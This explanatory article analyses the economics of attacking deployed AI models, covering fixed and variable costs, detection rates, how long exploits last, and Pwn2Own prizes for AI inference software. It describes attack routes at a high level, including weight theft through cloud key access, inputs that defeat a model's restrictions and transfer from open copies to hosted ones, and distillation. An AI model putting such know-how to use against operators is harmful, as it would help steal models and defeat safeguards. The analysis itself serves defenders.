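# The economics of scalable attacks on deployed AI models and inference systems

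## What scalable attacks are and which parts of a deployed model they target

A deployed AI model is a trained model in use, such as a chatbot that answers over the internet or a speech recogniser on a phone. An attacker may want to copy what the model does, steal its weights (the learned numbers that make it up), take over the computers that run it, use it at somebody else's expense, or push it into behaviour that its operator forbids. These attacks differ greatly in how their cost grows with the number of targets. Some cost almost the same against a million targets as against one, but the attacker has to pay for others again with each target.

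Online fraud has examples of both. Once a phisher has the servers and software, sending ten million fraudulent emails costs hardly more than sending five million, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* pointed out. Guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog also works sometimes, but somebody has to find out each dog's name. According to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

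Cormac Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), gave this contrast an exact form. Write C(N) for the total cost of attacking N users. An attack is scalable if

C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N),

which means that doubling the number of users far less than doubles the cost. In his contrast case the cost is proportional to the number attacked, C(N) ∝ N, so the second million users cost as much as the first. Phishing, worms and web pages that infect their visitors are scalable. Spear-phishing, where the attacker studies each victim before writing, is not. Some frauds change character halfway: the "Nigerian prince" letter starts as bulk email and turns into labour-intensive persuasion of each person who replies.

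Many real attacks combine both kinds of cost. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 to develop and then $1 per target. Going from 1,000 targets to 2,000 raises the total by about 1%, from $101,000 to $102,000. Going from one million to two million nearly doubles it, from $1.1 million to $2.1 million. Herley writes that any cost component proportional to the number of targets makes his condition impossible to satisfy. This is too strict when the number of targets is small, though it holds when the number is very large, so whether an attack scales depends partly on how many targets there are to reach. This is also why imposing a small cost per target can be a good defence. Herley's examples are a small charge on every email and address space layout randomisation, which moves a program's code to different memory addresses so that a single attack built around fixed addresses can't work on every machine.

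By his count, scalable attacks are a minority of attack types, because any attack that needs effort on each target is excluded. They are also conspicuous, since an attack that reaches millions of people alerts defenders as well as other criminals who would like to copy it.

Herley classes physical side-channel attacks as non-scalable. A side channel is a physical or timing trace, such as power use or radio emission, that reveals what a machine is doing. An attacker must get close to a machine to pick up a physical trace, and doing that for a million users costs a lot more than doing it for one. He guesses that perhaps one screen, printer or keyboard in 100,000 would be worth the effort. His argument seems right for these cases, where every victim's screen shows something different, but it is less convincing where many devices hold the same secret. If a manufacturer ships the same weights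 on a million phones, an attacker who wants them needs only one phone. In his talk *When hardware attacks scale*, the veteran security tester Marc Witteman says more generally that attackers have used hardware attacks to enable large-scale breaches.

A second qualification is that language models have made it cheaper to put effort into each target. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) searched half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron, as a thief might search a stolen mailbox. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 to run and found slightly more than 300 passwords, with just under 70% of its hits correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. The cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100 to run on all the emails, or about 40 to 67 cents per employee. Without human help, a model also found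 that one executive was having an affair with a colleague, which an attacker could use for blackmail.

Such a search is now cheap, but its cost is still proportional to the number of victims, so the attack remains non-scalable by Herley's test. In *Offense at Scale*, the firm Irregular uses "attacker scarcity" for the older assumption that skilled attacks need rare expertise and a lot of time, which limits how many targets they can reach. Based on its own tests of AI models on offensive tasks, Irregular thinks this limit is weakening.

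### What an attacker pays and earns

Four terms cover most of an attacker's costs and gains, and a hotel lock illustrates all of them. Security researcher Cody Brocious built a device for less than $50 that plugs into a port on a common make of hotel lock and can open it in seconds. Security Magazine reported that the device worked every time on a lock he had ordered online. On three hotel doors in New York, it opened one, on the second try.

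The *fixed cost* is what the attacker spends once, before the first success. Here it is the hours spent finding the flaw plus the price of the gadget. The *variable cost* is what the attacker spends on each further target, which here is the trip to the hotel and the minutes in the corridor. Failed attempts also add to the cost. On the New York figures, a burglar would visit about three doors for each one that opened. The *value per use* is what the attacker gains from one success, in money or some other benefit. A laptop from the room is worth what a buyer of stolen laptops will pay. *Replications* are the number of times the attacker repeats the attack. A profit formula combines these four quantities with the chance of detection.

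Every lock of this model has the same flaw, so the research is a fixed cost, and a second burglar with the same plans could skip most of it. The attack still does not scale, because a burglar has to visit every door. Repairs do not scale either. In *Security Vulnerabilities in VingCard Electronic Locks*, Bruce Schneier discussed a flaw in another make of lock and called the repair a nightmare because somebody has to update every lock individually.

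Value per use is easy to overestimate, as Herley shows with stolen bank passwords. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so the thief needs an accomplice, called a "money mule", who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible route. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Recruiting mules is harder to scale than stealing passwords, so it limits how much the thief can earn. A stolen AI model similarly earns nothing until somebody runs it on suitable chips or finds a buyer.

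### One request, from the client to the weights

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that the model is only one component of a deployed system, connected to sensors, data stores and other software. Tracing a request through the system shows which parts can be attacked. The details below come from the *Architecture Overview* in the documentation for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models.

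The request begins at the *client*, an app or script on the customer's side. It usually carries a secret key that the operator uses to identify whom to bill. Anyone who steals the key gets the customer's access at the customer's expense.

The next part is the *network interface*. In vLLM this is a process called the API server, which accepts web requests, cuts the text into tokens (the word fragments that the model computes with), loads any images and streams the answer back. Anyone with an account can send text to it, including attackers. Some attackers send inputs that defeat the model's restrictions. Others send large numbers of ordinary-looking questions and train their own model on the answers, which is called distillation. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a study from the research institute RAND, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026)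 examined generative AI systems component by component and found 31 classes of weakness. They rank training data as the greatest risk overall, but among the parts exposed once a model is in service, they single out the interfaces that users reach. They judge that many of the weaknesses can be only partly patched, because they arise from how the model learned and can't be traced to a faulty line of code. An input that exploits such a weakness may keep working for a long time.

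The interface passes requests to the rest of the *inference software*, the programs that load the weights and use them to answer requests. In vLLM, the engine core decides which requests to process at each step, and one worker process manages each chip. A typical server with four chips therefore runs six processes: the API server, the engine core and four workers. These programs have the same kinds of bugs as other software. A mistake in how they read incoming data can let an attacker run their own programs on the server. Many operators install the same software, so one such mistake may give attackers access to many servers.

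The workers load the weights onto *accelerators*, which are graphics processors or similar chips that do the arithmetic. In vLLM's example, a model with 405 billion parameters has about 810 gigabytes of weights, which 16 chips can share at roughly 50 gigabytes each. The chips need the weights and the user's text in readable form because, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet fast enough for models of this size. The weights and text are therefore unencrypted somewhere in the machine while the model runs. The paper lists ways an attacker might reach them there, including debugging features left switched on, faults in the isolation between programs, and side channels.

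When the *weights* are not in use, they are stored as files, which an operator can encrypt. A careful thief then targets whatever controls the key. In one scenario from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the thief takes over an administrator's account at the cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights, and changes the access policy so that the key service will decrypt them. A thief who gets only the encrypted file can keep it and wait for the key to leak.

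Stealing a model's weights does not fit easily into a count of targets. A hosted model may have ten million users but only one set of weights, so the theft happens once and Herley's N is one. The attacker gains afterwards by running the model as often as they can pay for computing, without needing anything more from the victim. The theft can therefore justify a very high fixed cost even if it is never repeated.

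### Three forms of deployment

How much of this path an attacker can reach depends on where the model runs. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* distinguishes cloud deployment, deployment on a customer's own premises, and open publication of the weights. The attacker's costs depend most on who holds the machine, which gives a slightly different division.

| Form of deployment | Who controls the hardware | Who sees the traffic | Who can change the model |
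|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, which users reach only over a network | The operator or its cloud provider | The operator, and normally the cloud provider | The operator, for all users at once |
| Model on a device that the user holds | The user, or anyone who buys or steals the device | The user; the maker only if the device reports back | The maker, through updates that each device must install; also a user who defeats the device's protections |
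| Openly released weights | Whoever runs a copy | Whoever runs that copy | Anyone with a copy; the publisher cannot alter copies already downloaded |

The operator's main advantage in defending a hosted model is that it sees the requests. It can count them, notice strange patterns, close an account, or change the model overnight so that an attack that worked the day before fails for every attacker. If the model runs on a cloud provider's machines, the model's owner has to trust that provider too. Cohere, which sells hosted models, warns in its *Security Model* documentation that whoever supplies the computing infrastructure can ordinarily read anything in the host machine's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping the data in a sealed area of the hardware that even the machine's own operating system cannot access. The hardware also provides a cryptographic proof,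 called attestation, that the expected software is running inside.

An attacker who owns a phone or car with a model on it can query the model without an operator counting the queries, and can also open the device and measure the chip. Repairs reach only the devices that install them. This is a milder form of the hotel's problem with its locks, since these updates can be sent over a network. A model on a business customer's own servers falls between the first two rows. The customer has physical access to the hardware, as a phone's owner does, but there are few copies and the model's owner knows who has them.

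Attackers don't need to steal openly released weights, but the weights are useful for developing attacks, because inputs that defeat a private copy of a model are likely to defeat the same model elsewhere. This includes hosted services run by companies that download an open model and sell access to it. Such a company can monitor its customers' requests and close their accounts, but it can't see the attempts an attacker makes on a private copy before sending the first request.

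## How an attacker's profit is calculated

An attacker who uses an attack n times earns v from each use and spends c on it, after spending F to develop the attack. The profit is therefore

profit = n(v − c) − F,

and the attack breaks even when

n = F/(v − c).

Suppose an attack costs $20,000 to develop, and each use costs $10 and earns $60. The attacker makes $50 per use, so they recover the development cost after 400 uses and profit by $50 from each use after that. If each use earns less than it costs, repeating the attack only increases the loss. This could happen to a thief selling answers from a stolen language model if chip rental were so expensive that each answer cost more to compute than customers would pay.

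Carlini and colleagues use almost the same formula to explain why attackers tend to ignore software with few users. An exploit (a working method of taking advantage of a flaw) is probably cheaper to develop for a program with 10,000 users than for one with 10 million, but it is not a thousand times cheaper. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) makes the same point about market share, noting that one exploit for software with half the market exposes half the machines an attacker can reach.

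### Three worked cases

The profit formula n(v − c) − F comes from slides that Witteman presented in 2017. The slides print it as p = n · v − c_v − c_f, where c_v is the variable cost and c_f the fixed cost. Read literally, the printed version subtracts the variable cost only once, however often the attacker repeats the attack, but Witteman's figures show that he meant a cost per use. For his payment-card case, the literal reading gives a profit of €19,900, but his table gives €10,000, which matches n(v − c) − F.

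In one attack, criminals who have stolen payment cards but don't know the PINs put a device between the card and the shop's terminal to get round the PIN check. In a retail hack, criminals break into a shop's network and copy cardholders' details. Pay-TV decoders contain a smart card that produces temporary keys to unlock the channels. In card sharing, fraudsters distribute the keys from one card to people who have not paid for a subscription.

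| Case | Fixed cost | Variable cost | Value per use | Uses | Profit | Uses needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment-card interception | €30,000 | €100 | €500 | 100 | €10,000 | 75 |
| Retail hack | €20,000 | €1 | €25 | 10,000 | €220,000 | 834 |
| Pay-TV card sharing | €10,000 | €10 | €100 | 1,000,000 | €89.99 million | 112 |

Witteman offers these round numbers as examples of how the formula behaves, not as data on what real criminals earned. Card sharing makes about 9,000 times as much as payment-card interception, even though it makes less than a quarter as much per use. Doubling the variable cost of payment-card interception would wipe out its profit, and doubling its fixed cost would turn the profit into a loss of €20,000. By contrast, doubling either cost of the retail hack would reduce its profit by less than 10%.

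These cases assume that every use succeeds. When some fail, the attacker still pays c for them, so v has to be an average over all attempts. Carlini and colleagues argue that failures matter little to criminals who use language models, because if 10% of attempts fail, the attacks lose only 10% of their value. Takings do fall by 10%, but profit falls by more because the costs stay the same. In the payment-card case, a 10% failure rate lowers average takings from €500 to €450 per use and halves the profit to €5,000.

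Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, applied the same division of costs to machine learning. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that cause a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to make a mistake. The attacker's initial costs include studying the victim, training a substitute model to practise on and buying hardware. The costs of each use include the computing needed to find the right changes and any fee that the model's provider charges per prediction. In their model, making an attempt is worthwhile if the success rate is higher than

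(cost per attempt + loss from a failure) / (gain from a success + loss from a failure).

If an attempt costs $1, a success earns $50 and a failure has no further cost, the attacker needs a success rate of 2% to break even. If each failure also costs the attacker $10, perhaps because it helps the defender recognise later attempts, the required rate rises to just over 18%. Samsinger and colleagues expect the required rate to be close to zero in practice, because most such crimes go unpunished, and they conclude that a rational attacker will always attack. But their model includes the initial cost whether or not the attack goes ahead, so that cost can't deter anyone, and the conclusion holds only for attackers who have already paid it. Someone still deciding whether to start must expect to use the attack enough times to recover the initial cost.

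### How detection limits the number of uses

How many times an attacker can use an exploit depends partly on how soon defenders notice. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (2003), worked out what an exploit is worth to a thief who uses it on one organisation after another, through an unreported flaw in software they all run. Each theft may reveal the flaw, in which case the software's maker repairs it and the thief has to stop.

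Let s be the chance that a theft succeeds, q the chance that the thief is convicted for it, and K the penalty in money or its equivalent. The thief then expects to gain sv − qK from one theft. With probability 1 − d the theft does not expose the flaw, and the thief still has a working exploit. Schechter and Smith assume at first that identical targets never run out, so an exploit that survives is worth as much after a theft as before it. If E is this value, then

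E = (sv − qK) + (1 − d)E,

and solving for E gives

E = (sv − qK)/d.

If each theft has probability d of being detected, and detection ends the exploit, the exploit lasts for 1/d thefts on average. Doubling d halves the exploit's value, because each theft earns the same but the thief can expect only half as many. Better detection therefore reduces the thief's income even if the police never catch anyone.

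As an invented example, suppose each attempted theft has a 50% chance of yielding $10,000 and a 1% chance of bringing a penalty equivalent to $100,000. The expected gain is $4,000 per attempt. If d is 5%, the exploit lasts for 20 attempts on average and is worth $80,000. If d is 10%, it is worth $40,000. For a thief who paid $60,000 to develop the exploit, raising d from 5% to 10% turns an expected profit of $20,000 into an expected loss of $20,000. Halving the chance of success would hurt the thief even more. The expected penalty would stay the same, so the expected gain would fall to $1,500 per attempt, and with d at 5% the exploit would be worth $30,000.

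When targets differ, the thief must also choose which to rob first, since the exploit may stop working before the last one. If robbing one target does not change the odds at the next, the equations imply that the thief should start where (sv − qK)/d is highest. A target that offers $4,000 with a 5% chance of detection should come before one that offers $6,000 with a 10% chance. An organisation that detects attacks well therefore comes later in the order, and another target may end the thefts before the thief reaches it. Schechter and Smith argue that organisations which share information about attacks also become less attractive, because robbing them makes later thefts harder. The same reasoning should apply to companies that sell access to the same open model. An attacker with an input that works on all of them would do best to start with a company where success is valuable and monitoring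 is poor.

### Attacking everywhere before a patch arrives

A thief who expects the first use to reveal the flaw can automate the attack and hit many targets at once. Schechter and Smith call this a parallel thief. They assume that the patch comes too late to protect the remaining targets, so d drops out of the calculation. The thief now risks losing everything through one mistake, since the police could trace the attack and recover the loot, or the victims could secure their machines before the thief has taken it.

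Suppose each target holds loot worth v and adds r to the chance of losing all of it. With n targets, the thief's expected takings are

nv(1 − nr).

Each additional target adds v to the loot but raises the chance of losing all of it by r. The thief should stop where these two effects balance. For targets with equal loot, Schechter and Smith put this point at n = P/r + 1, where P is the chance of keeping the loot. If r is also the same for every target, then P = 1 − nr and n is about 1/(2r). With r at 0.01% and v at $100, the thief should attack about 5,000 targets, which gives an even chance of keeping $500,000, or $250,000 on average. Attacking 9,000 would reduce the average to $90,000. Doubling r halves both the best number of targets and the expected takings. If the expected takings fall below the cost of developing the attack, the thief has no reason to develop it.

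Automation has drawbacks for the thief, because a program has to recognise what is worth stealing without human help and relies on the same assumptions about every victim's defences. But if all the victims use the same security product, a thief who gets past it once takes very little extra risk with each further victim. Schechter and Smith therefore favour defences that differ from one organisation to another.

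The all-or-nothing assumption suits assets that victims can protect or recover after a break-in. It fits copied data less well, because securing a server does not recover model weights that an attacker has already copied elsewhere.

### Profit with detection included

Witteman's formula takes the number of uses as given, while Schechter and Smith's simplest model of a serial thief assumes the thief never runs out of targets. The two are easy to combine, but neither source does so, so the combined model below extends their work and is not a published result.

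Suppose there are N targets, the attacker takes them one at a time, and each use has the same chance d of ending the attack everywhere. The first use is certain to happen. The second happens with probability 1 − d, the third with probability (1 − d)², and so on up to the last target. The expected number of uses is the sum of these probabilities:

1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … + (1 − d)^(N − 1) = (1 − (1 − d)^N)/d.

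Putting this in place of n gives

expected profit = (v − c) · (1 − (1 − d)^N)/d − F,

where v is the average over all attempts, including failures. The table applies this to an attack that costs $50,000 to develop, earns $100 per use after variable costs, and has 10,000 possible targets.

| Chance of detection per use (d) | Expected uses | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $950,000 |
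| 0.01% | about 6,300 | about $582,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about $50,000 |
| 0.2% | 500 | $0 |
| 0.5% | 200 | −$30,000 |

When the detection probability d is very small, the attacker runs out of targets before being detected, so the expected number of uses is close to the number of targets, N. When d is larger, detection comes first, so the expected number is close to 1/d and extra targets add almost nothing. If d is 0.1%, for example, raising the number of targets from 10,000 to ten million adds less than one expected use. A defender can't easily change how many people use a popular model, but may be able to raise d.

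With plenty of targets, the attacker breaks even when d = (v − c)/F. On Witteman's figures, this is 0.9% for card sharing and 0.12% for the retail hack. For payment-card interception it is about 0.6%, allowing for the criminals having only 100 cards. Card sharing, which earned almost €90 million, would therefore stop being profitable at a detection probability not much higher than the one for payment-card interception, which earned €10,000. Even at a detection probability of 0.1%, card sharing would make only about €80,000.

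These results depend on the assumption that a single detection ends the attack everywhere. That is reasonable when one operator hosts the model and can change it for all users, but much less reasonable for software on thousands of machines with different owners, because many copies stay vulnerable after the maker publishes a fix.

### How long exploits last in practice

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) assumes a constant patching rate in the second situation, so the number of vulnerable machines shrinks by the same proportion in each period. The paper cites research in which organisations took more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable systems. If reaching 90% took exactly six months, half of the systems would still be vulnerable after about eight weeks under this model. An attacker can therefore keep earning from a flaw after it becomes public.

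One model predicts that mass attackers will keep using an old exploit until its income falls far enough to justify the fixed cost of a new one. A test of this prediction used about two million attack records from the security company Symantec to compare the flaw attackers first tried on a machine with those they tried later. A later attack was more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) similarly reports that mass attackers reuse exploits for almost two years before replacing them.

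Exploits that their owners keep secret may last much longer. Ablon and Bogart's RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, found that exploits for flaws still unknown to the software's makers lasted 6.9 years on average. The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter of them lasted a decade or more and another quarter less than 18 months. The researchers found no pattern in which ones lasted. Makers did not repair severe flaws, or flaws in widely available programs, any faster than others. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that the study's sample was small and possibly unusual.

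All these figures describe ordinary software and use data from before language models could help defenders and rival attackers search for flaws, so they may overstate how long an exploit survives today. They are a better guide to inference software than to inputs that defeat a hosted model's restrictions, because the model's operator may be able to block those inputs in a day.

Averages also hide how unevenly attackers use their exploits. According to *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling*, a search of historical attack records found fewer than twenty exploits for flaws that the makers did not yet know about. Two of these together accounted for two million attacks, and the rest for almost none.

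### Finding good targets and getting paid

The analysis so far has assumed that every target is worth attacking. Herley shows how much harder it is to make a profit when good targets are rare. He requires the average gain over all attempts to exceed the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money, so an example of one lucrative victim is not enough. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* states that large-scale attacks have to be profitable in expectation, not only in particular scenarios.

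Let b be the share of a population that is worth attacking, and h the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to profit. (Herley writes d and T, but d already stands for detection here.) The attacker has to pick victims by visible signs, such as their occupation or postcode. If a share t of the good targets shows these signs and a share f of everybody else does too, then for small b the attacker needs, approximately,

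t/f ≥ h/b.

If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must succeed, the signs an attacker uses to choose targets have to be 500 times as common among good targets as among other people. Few tests are this accurate. Herley gives a ratio of about 14.5 for mammograms and 7.8 for diagnosing appendicitis before surgery. A criminal who could identify victims as accurately as doctors detect cancer with mammograms would find one good target in about 700 attacks.

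An attacker can require stronger signs that someone is worth attacking, but will then miss most of the people who are. On Herley's example curve, an attacker who needs a ratio of 10,000 reaches fewer than 1% of them. It is also hard to learn which signs to look for before finding many victims.

As good targets become rarer, an attacker needs much more accurate ways to identify them. Suppose one person in 100 is worth attacking, and 90% of the people who show certain signs are worth attacking. If only one person in 100,000 were worth attacking, the second figure would fall to about 0.9% by Bayes' theorem. (Herley gives 0.09%, apparently because he uses an approximation that works only for small probabilities.) Herley suggests making this problem worse for attackers, for example by creating fake bank accounts that look worth robbing but only waste their time.

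In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argued that an attacker who has to work on each victim needs value to be visible and concentrated in a few places. The weights of the most capable AI models meet both conditions, since anyone can name the companies that own them. An attacker with an exploit for a popular inference program has more trouble finding valuable targets, because many servers may run the program and it may be difficult to tell from the outside which of them hold anything worth selling.

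Breaking into a good target earns an attacker nothing until they turn the access into money. Herley cites a market in which criminals paid $100 to $180 per thousand hacked computers in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. At these prices, an attack with a fixed cost of $50,000 and no variable cost would have to compromise 278,000 to 500,000 computers to break even. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. In another of Herley's examples, attackers spent several hours getting into the journalist Matt Honan's Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices. Herley thinks Honan was almost certainly wrong to feel lucky that they had not gone on to his bank account, because anyone who tried to make money from what the attackers had would probably have been disappointed.

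His figures are more than a decade old, and his view of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, is out of date. He mentioned it only as one possible strategy that works best on people without good backups. By 2025, Carlini and colleagues described it as one of the most popular ways of making money from a hacked computer. It works on almost any machine that stores data, the expected profit per victim is high, and criminals can get ready-made tools for it. An exploit can therefore become much more valuable without changing if somebody finds a better way to make money from the access it provides.

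### Attackers who do not need a profit

The break-even condition applies only to attackers who want money. Carlini and colleagues list attackers with other motives, including the programmer who wrote the Morris worm, an early program that spread itself across the internet, out of curiosity, and the activists who in 1996 changed the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice". Governments attack to spy on rivals or to disable their infrastructure. Herley points out that many of these attackers are finished once they get in, so they don't need an accomplice at a bank or a buyer for what they took.

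For such attackers, v is whatever the result is worth to them or their sponsor, which may be unrelated to its market price. A government could reasonably spend $10 million stealing a model's weights even if no buyer would pay that much for them. Its budget still limits F + nc, but the operation doesn't have to recover its costs.

Detection also matters less to some attackers. Schechter and Smith note that terrorists, like thieves, can spread the cost of one exploit over many victims, but benefit from the damage even if they never collect any loot. They probably also believe they have less to lose if caught. A business competitor may gain a great deal from harming one particular company, so it has little use for an exploit that works on thousands of others and can look instead for mistakes in how that company set up its systems.

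The formula applies to profit-seekers, but outsiders can seldom fill in the numbers. Allodi and colleagues point out that they could not observe when attackers introduced a new exploit unless the attackers cooperated, and that no data from victims' machines show exactly how much an attack earned. Estimates of F, c and v for real attacks therefore involve a lot of guesswork. Comparisons are often more reliable than totals. For example, doubling d halves the value of a serial thief's exploit, whatever the exploit earns per use, if the other quantities stay the same.

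Expected profit is also a poor predictor of one attacker's result. In the example with 10,000 targets and a detection probability of 0.1%, the average profit is about $50,000, but the attack needs 500 uses to break even, and defenders have about a 39% chance of stopping it before then. At 0.2%, where the average profit is zero, about 63% of attackers would lose money, and the profits of a minority with long runs would offset those losses. Allodi and colleagues assume that attackers care only about the average. An attacker who can't afford to lose the $50,000 might not take the risk, while one hoping for a long run might take it even if the expected profit is negative.

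The value per use can be just as uneven. Suppose one victim in 1,000 has something worth $1 million and the others have nothing of value. The average value is $1,000 per victim, so an attack that costs $500 per victim looks profitable. An observer who studied 100 victims would have about a 90% chance of seeing no gain, and might well conclude that nobody would attempt the attack.

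## The cost of finding the first working attack

Laboratories that test smart cards divide an attack into two phases, which match the fixed and variable costs in the profit formula fairly closely. *Identification* means finding an attack, building any equipment it needs, and showing that it works on one device. *Exploitation* means repeating the attack on another device by following instructions from the first phase. Identification may take an expert several months, but exploitation is often quicker and needs less skill because the instructions specify details such as where on the chip to aim a laser and when to fire it.

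These definitions come from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), a guide to rating how difficult an attack is. The Common Criteria, a more general standard for security testing, does not separate the phases, but smart-card evaluators do because an attack that took months to find can become easy for everyone to repeat once somebody publishes the instructions. They assume the second attacker knows everything the first one learned. The guide treats this as a worst case, since rival criminal gangs may not share a profitable method.

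### Scoring an attack

Evaluators give harder attacks more points. In each phase, they score the time an attack takes and the expertise, inside knowledge, number of devices and equipment it requires. In the first phase, they also give points if the attacker needs special test samples, such as devices with some protections switched off.

Suppose an expert spends three months working out how to extract a secret key from a card's chip, using specialised equipment and confidential documents. A moderately skilled person can then do the same to another card in less than a day. Under the current version of the guide, the attack scores as follows.

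| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three months | 5 | Less than a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the device | Documents under a non-disclosure agreement | 2 | Nothing beyond the instructions | 0 |
| Devices needed | Fewer than 10 | 0 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised (€10,000 to €200,000) | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
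| Special test samples | None | 0 | Not applicable | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | | 9 |

The total is 24 points. If no easier attack exists, the card is rated as resistant to attackers of "Enhanced-Basic" ability (21 to 24 points). The top rating requires at least 31 points, and a card with fewer than 16 gets no rating.

If every card of this type holds the same key, anyone who extracts it from one card has it for all of them, so evaluators give no points for exploitation. The total falls to 15 and the card gets no rating, although the first extraction is as hard as before.

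The sum of the two phases is a poor guide to profit because it counts exploitation only once. Suppose another attack also scores 24. It needs only a proficient person to develop it, which lowers the score by three points, but it takes two or three weeks on each further card, which raises the score by three. A criminal with a thousand cards to attack would much prefer the first attack, so the subtotals for each phase matter more than the total.

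The guide was written for smart cards, but its point system also shows what protects open-source inference software. Anyone can read the code and run as many copies as they like, and a high-end graphics card counts as standard equipment. If an expert needs two months to find a flaw and a beginner can then use the finished attack program within an hour, identification scores 11 points and exploitation 2. Nearly all the difficulty comes from the expert's time and skill, which language models may make cheaper.

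### What people pay for a working exploit

Points can rank attacks, but they do not convert into money. One source of prices is Pwn2Own, a contest that pays security researchers who break into products through flaws the makers don't yet know about. Its Berlin event added an AI category with six targets in 2025. According to Trend Micro, whose Zero Day Initiative runs the contest, entrants had to run their own code on the target, so getting a model to misbehave was not enough. In 2026 the organisers expanded the category to 13 targets, including coding agents, AI programs that write and run software for a user.

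The prizes below come from the daily results in Childs (2025), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, and Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*.

| Target | What it does | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Triton Inference Server | Runs models and answers requests | $30,000; four awards of $15,000 for flaws NVIDIA already knew about; two failures | No attempts |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Gives isolated programs access to NVIDIA chips | $30,000 | $50,000, then $25,000; one failure |
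| Chroma | Stores data for AI applications | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Redis | Stores data for many kinds of application | $40,000 | No attempts |
| LM Studio | Runs models on a user's own computer | No attempts | $40,000, then $20,000 |
| LiteLLM | Passes requests to different models | No attempts | $40,000; $17,750 and $8,000 for entries that used known flaws |
| Ollama | Runs models on a user's own machine | No attempts | $28,000, with one known flaw |
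| NVIDIA Megatron Bridge | Converts models between file formats | No attempts | $20,000; two awards of $10,000; $2,500 for a known flaw |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | Stores data for AI applications | No attempts | One failure |
| Claude Code, Codex and Cursor | Coding agents | No attempts | Ten awards of $10,000 to $40,000; one failure |

The AI awards add up to $180,000 in 2025 and $496,250 in 2026. (SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn Over $1 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) gives $140,000 for 2025, less than the sum of the daily results.) Individual exploits of other kinds of software earned much more. In 2026, Childs reported $200,000 each for exploits of Microsoft's Exchange email server and VMware's ESXi, which runs many virtual computers on one machine.

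The organisers choose these prizes, and the same work can earn different amounts, so the $40,000 prize for LM Studio is not a fixed cost of a working attack on it. In 2026, two teams each broke the Container Toolkit with a single flaw. The first received $50,000 and the second, in a later round, $25,000. A team also earns less if the maker or an earlier contestant already knew about its flaw. This would matter much less to a criminal, because an exploit for a known flaw works until somebody fixes the flaw. NVIDIA knew about the flaws behind four of the Triton awards in 2025 but had not yet fixed them.

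Contestants also bear the cost of attempts that earn nothing. The seven attempts on Triton earned $90,000, an average of about $12,900, although the full prize was $30,000. In 2026 the average across the 26 attempts on AI targets was about $19,100. Researchers who care only about money have no reason to spend more than they expect to win, so these averages may be better guides to cost than the headline prizes. The averages are still rough, partly because they leave out people who searched and found nothing. Some researchers also probably spend more than they expect to win because success helps their careers, while a lucky contestant may find a flaw in an afternoon and collect the full prize.

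A criminal operation also takes more than a contest exploit. An attack on the Container Toolkit works only for someone who already has access to the isolated program, so a criminal might need another exploit to gain that access. Other costs are higher for contestants than for criminals. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) points out that Ollama's frequent updates can ruin weeks of work just before the contest. A criminal can still use the same exploit on machines that have not installed the update. But if a hosted service updates everything at once, each update can ruin a criminal's work too, and the criminal may have to pay part of F again.

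### When searching becomes cheap

Carlini and colleagues argue that language models change which programs are worth attacking. They write the value of an attack as

value = (profit per exploit) × (number of users affected) − (cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit).

Attackers have mostly ignored programs with few users because, under the profit formula n(v − c) − F, a small number of victims rarely covers the cost of the search. By one estimate, if the search costs even $1,000, an attacker needs several thousand potential victims to expect any profit. Honest researchers also neglect little-used programs, which rarely offer rewards or recognition, so many easy flaws remain in them because nobody has looked. A model can change this without matching a human expert if it searches cheaply enough to make some programs profitable to attack for the first time.

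To test the idea, the team downloaded 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users and less than 500 kilobytes of code. They gave the code to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and asked it to report any flaws it found. The model reported flaws in 54 extensions. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of high severity and 16 of medium severity.

Running the model cost $270, or $1.35 per extension, $14 per confirmed flaw and $90 per high-severity flaw. Carlini and colleagues concluded that such a search was very unlikely to be profitable yet. They cite an average reward of $501 for one common type of web flaw at companies with millions of users, and a flaw in an extension with a few hundred users should be worth far less.

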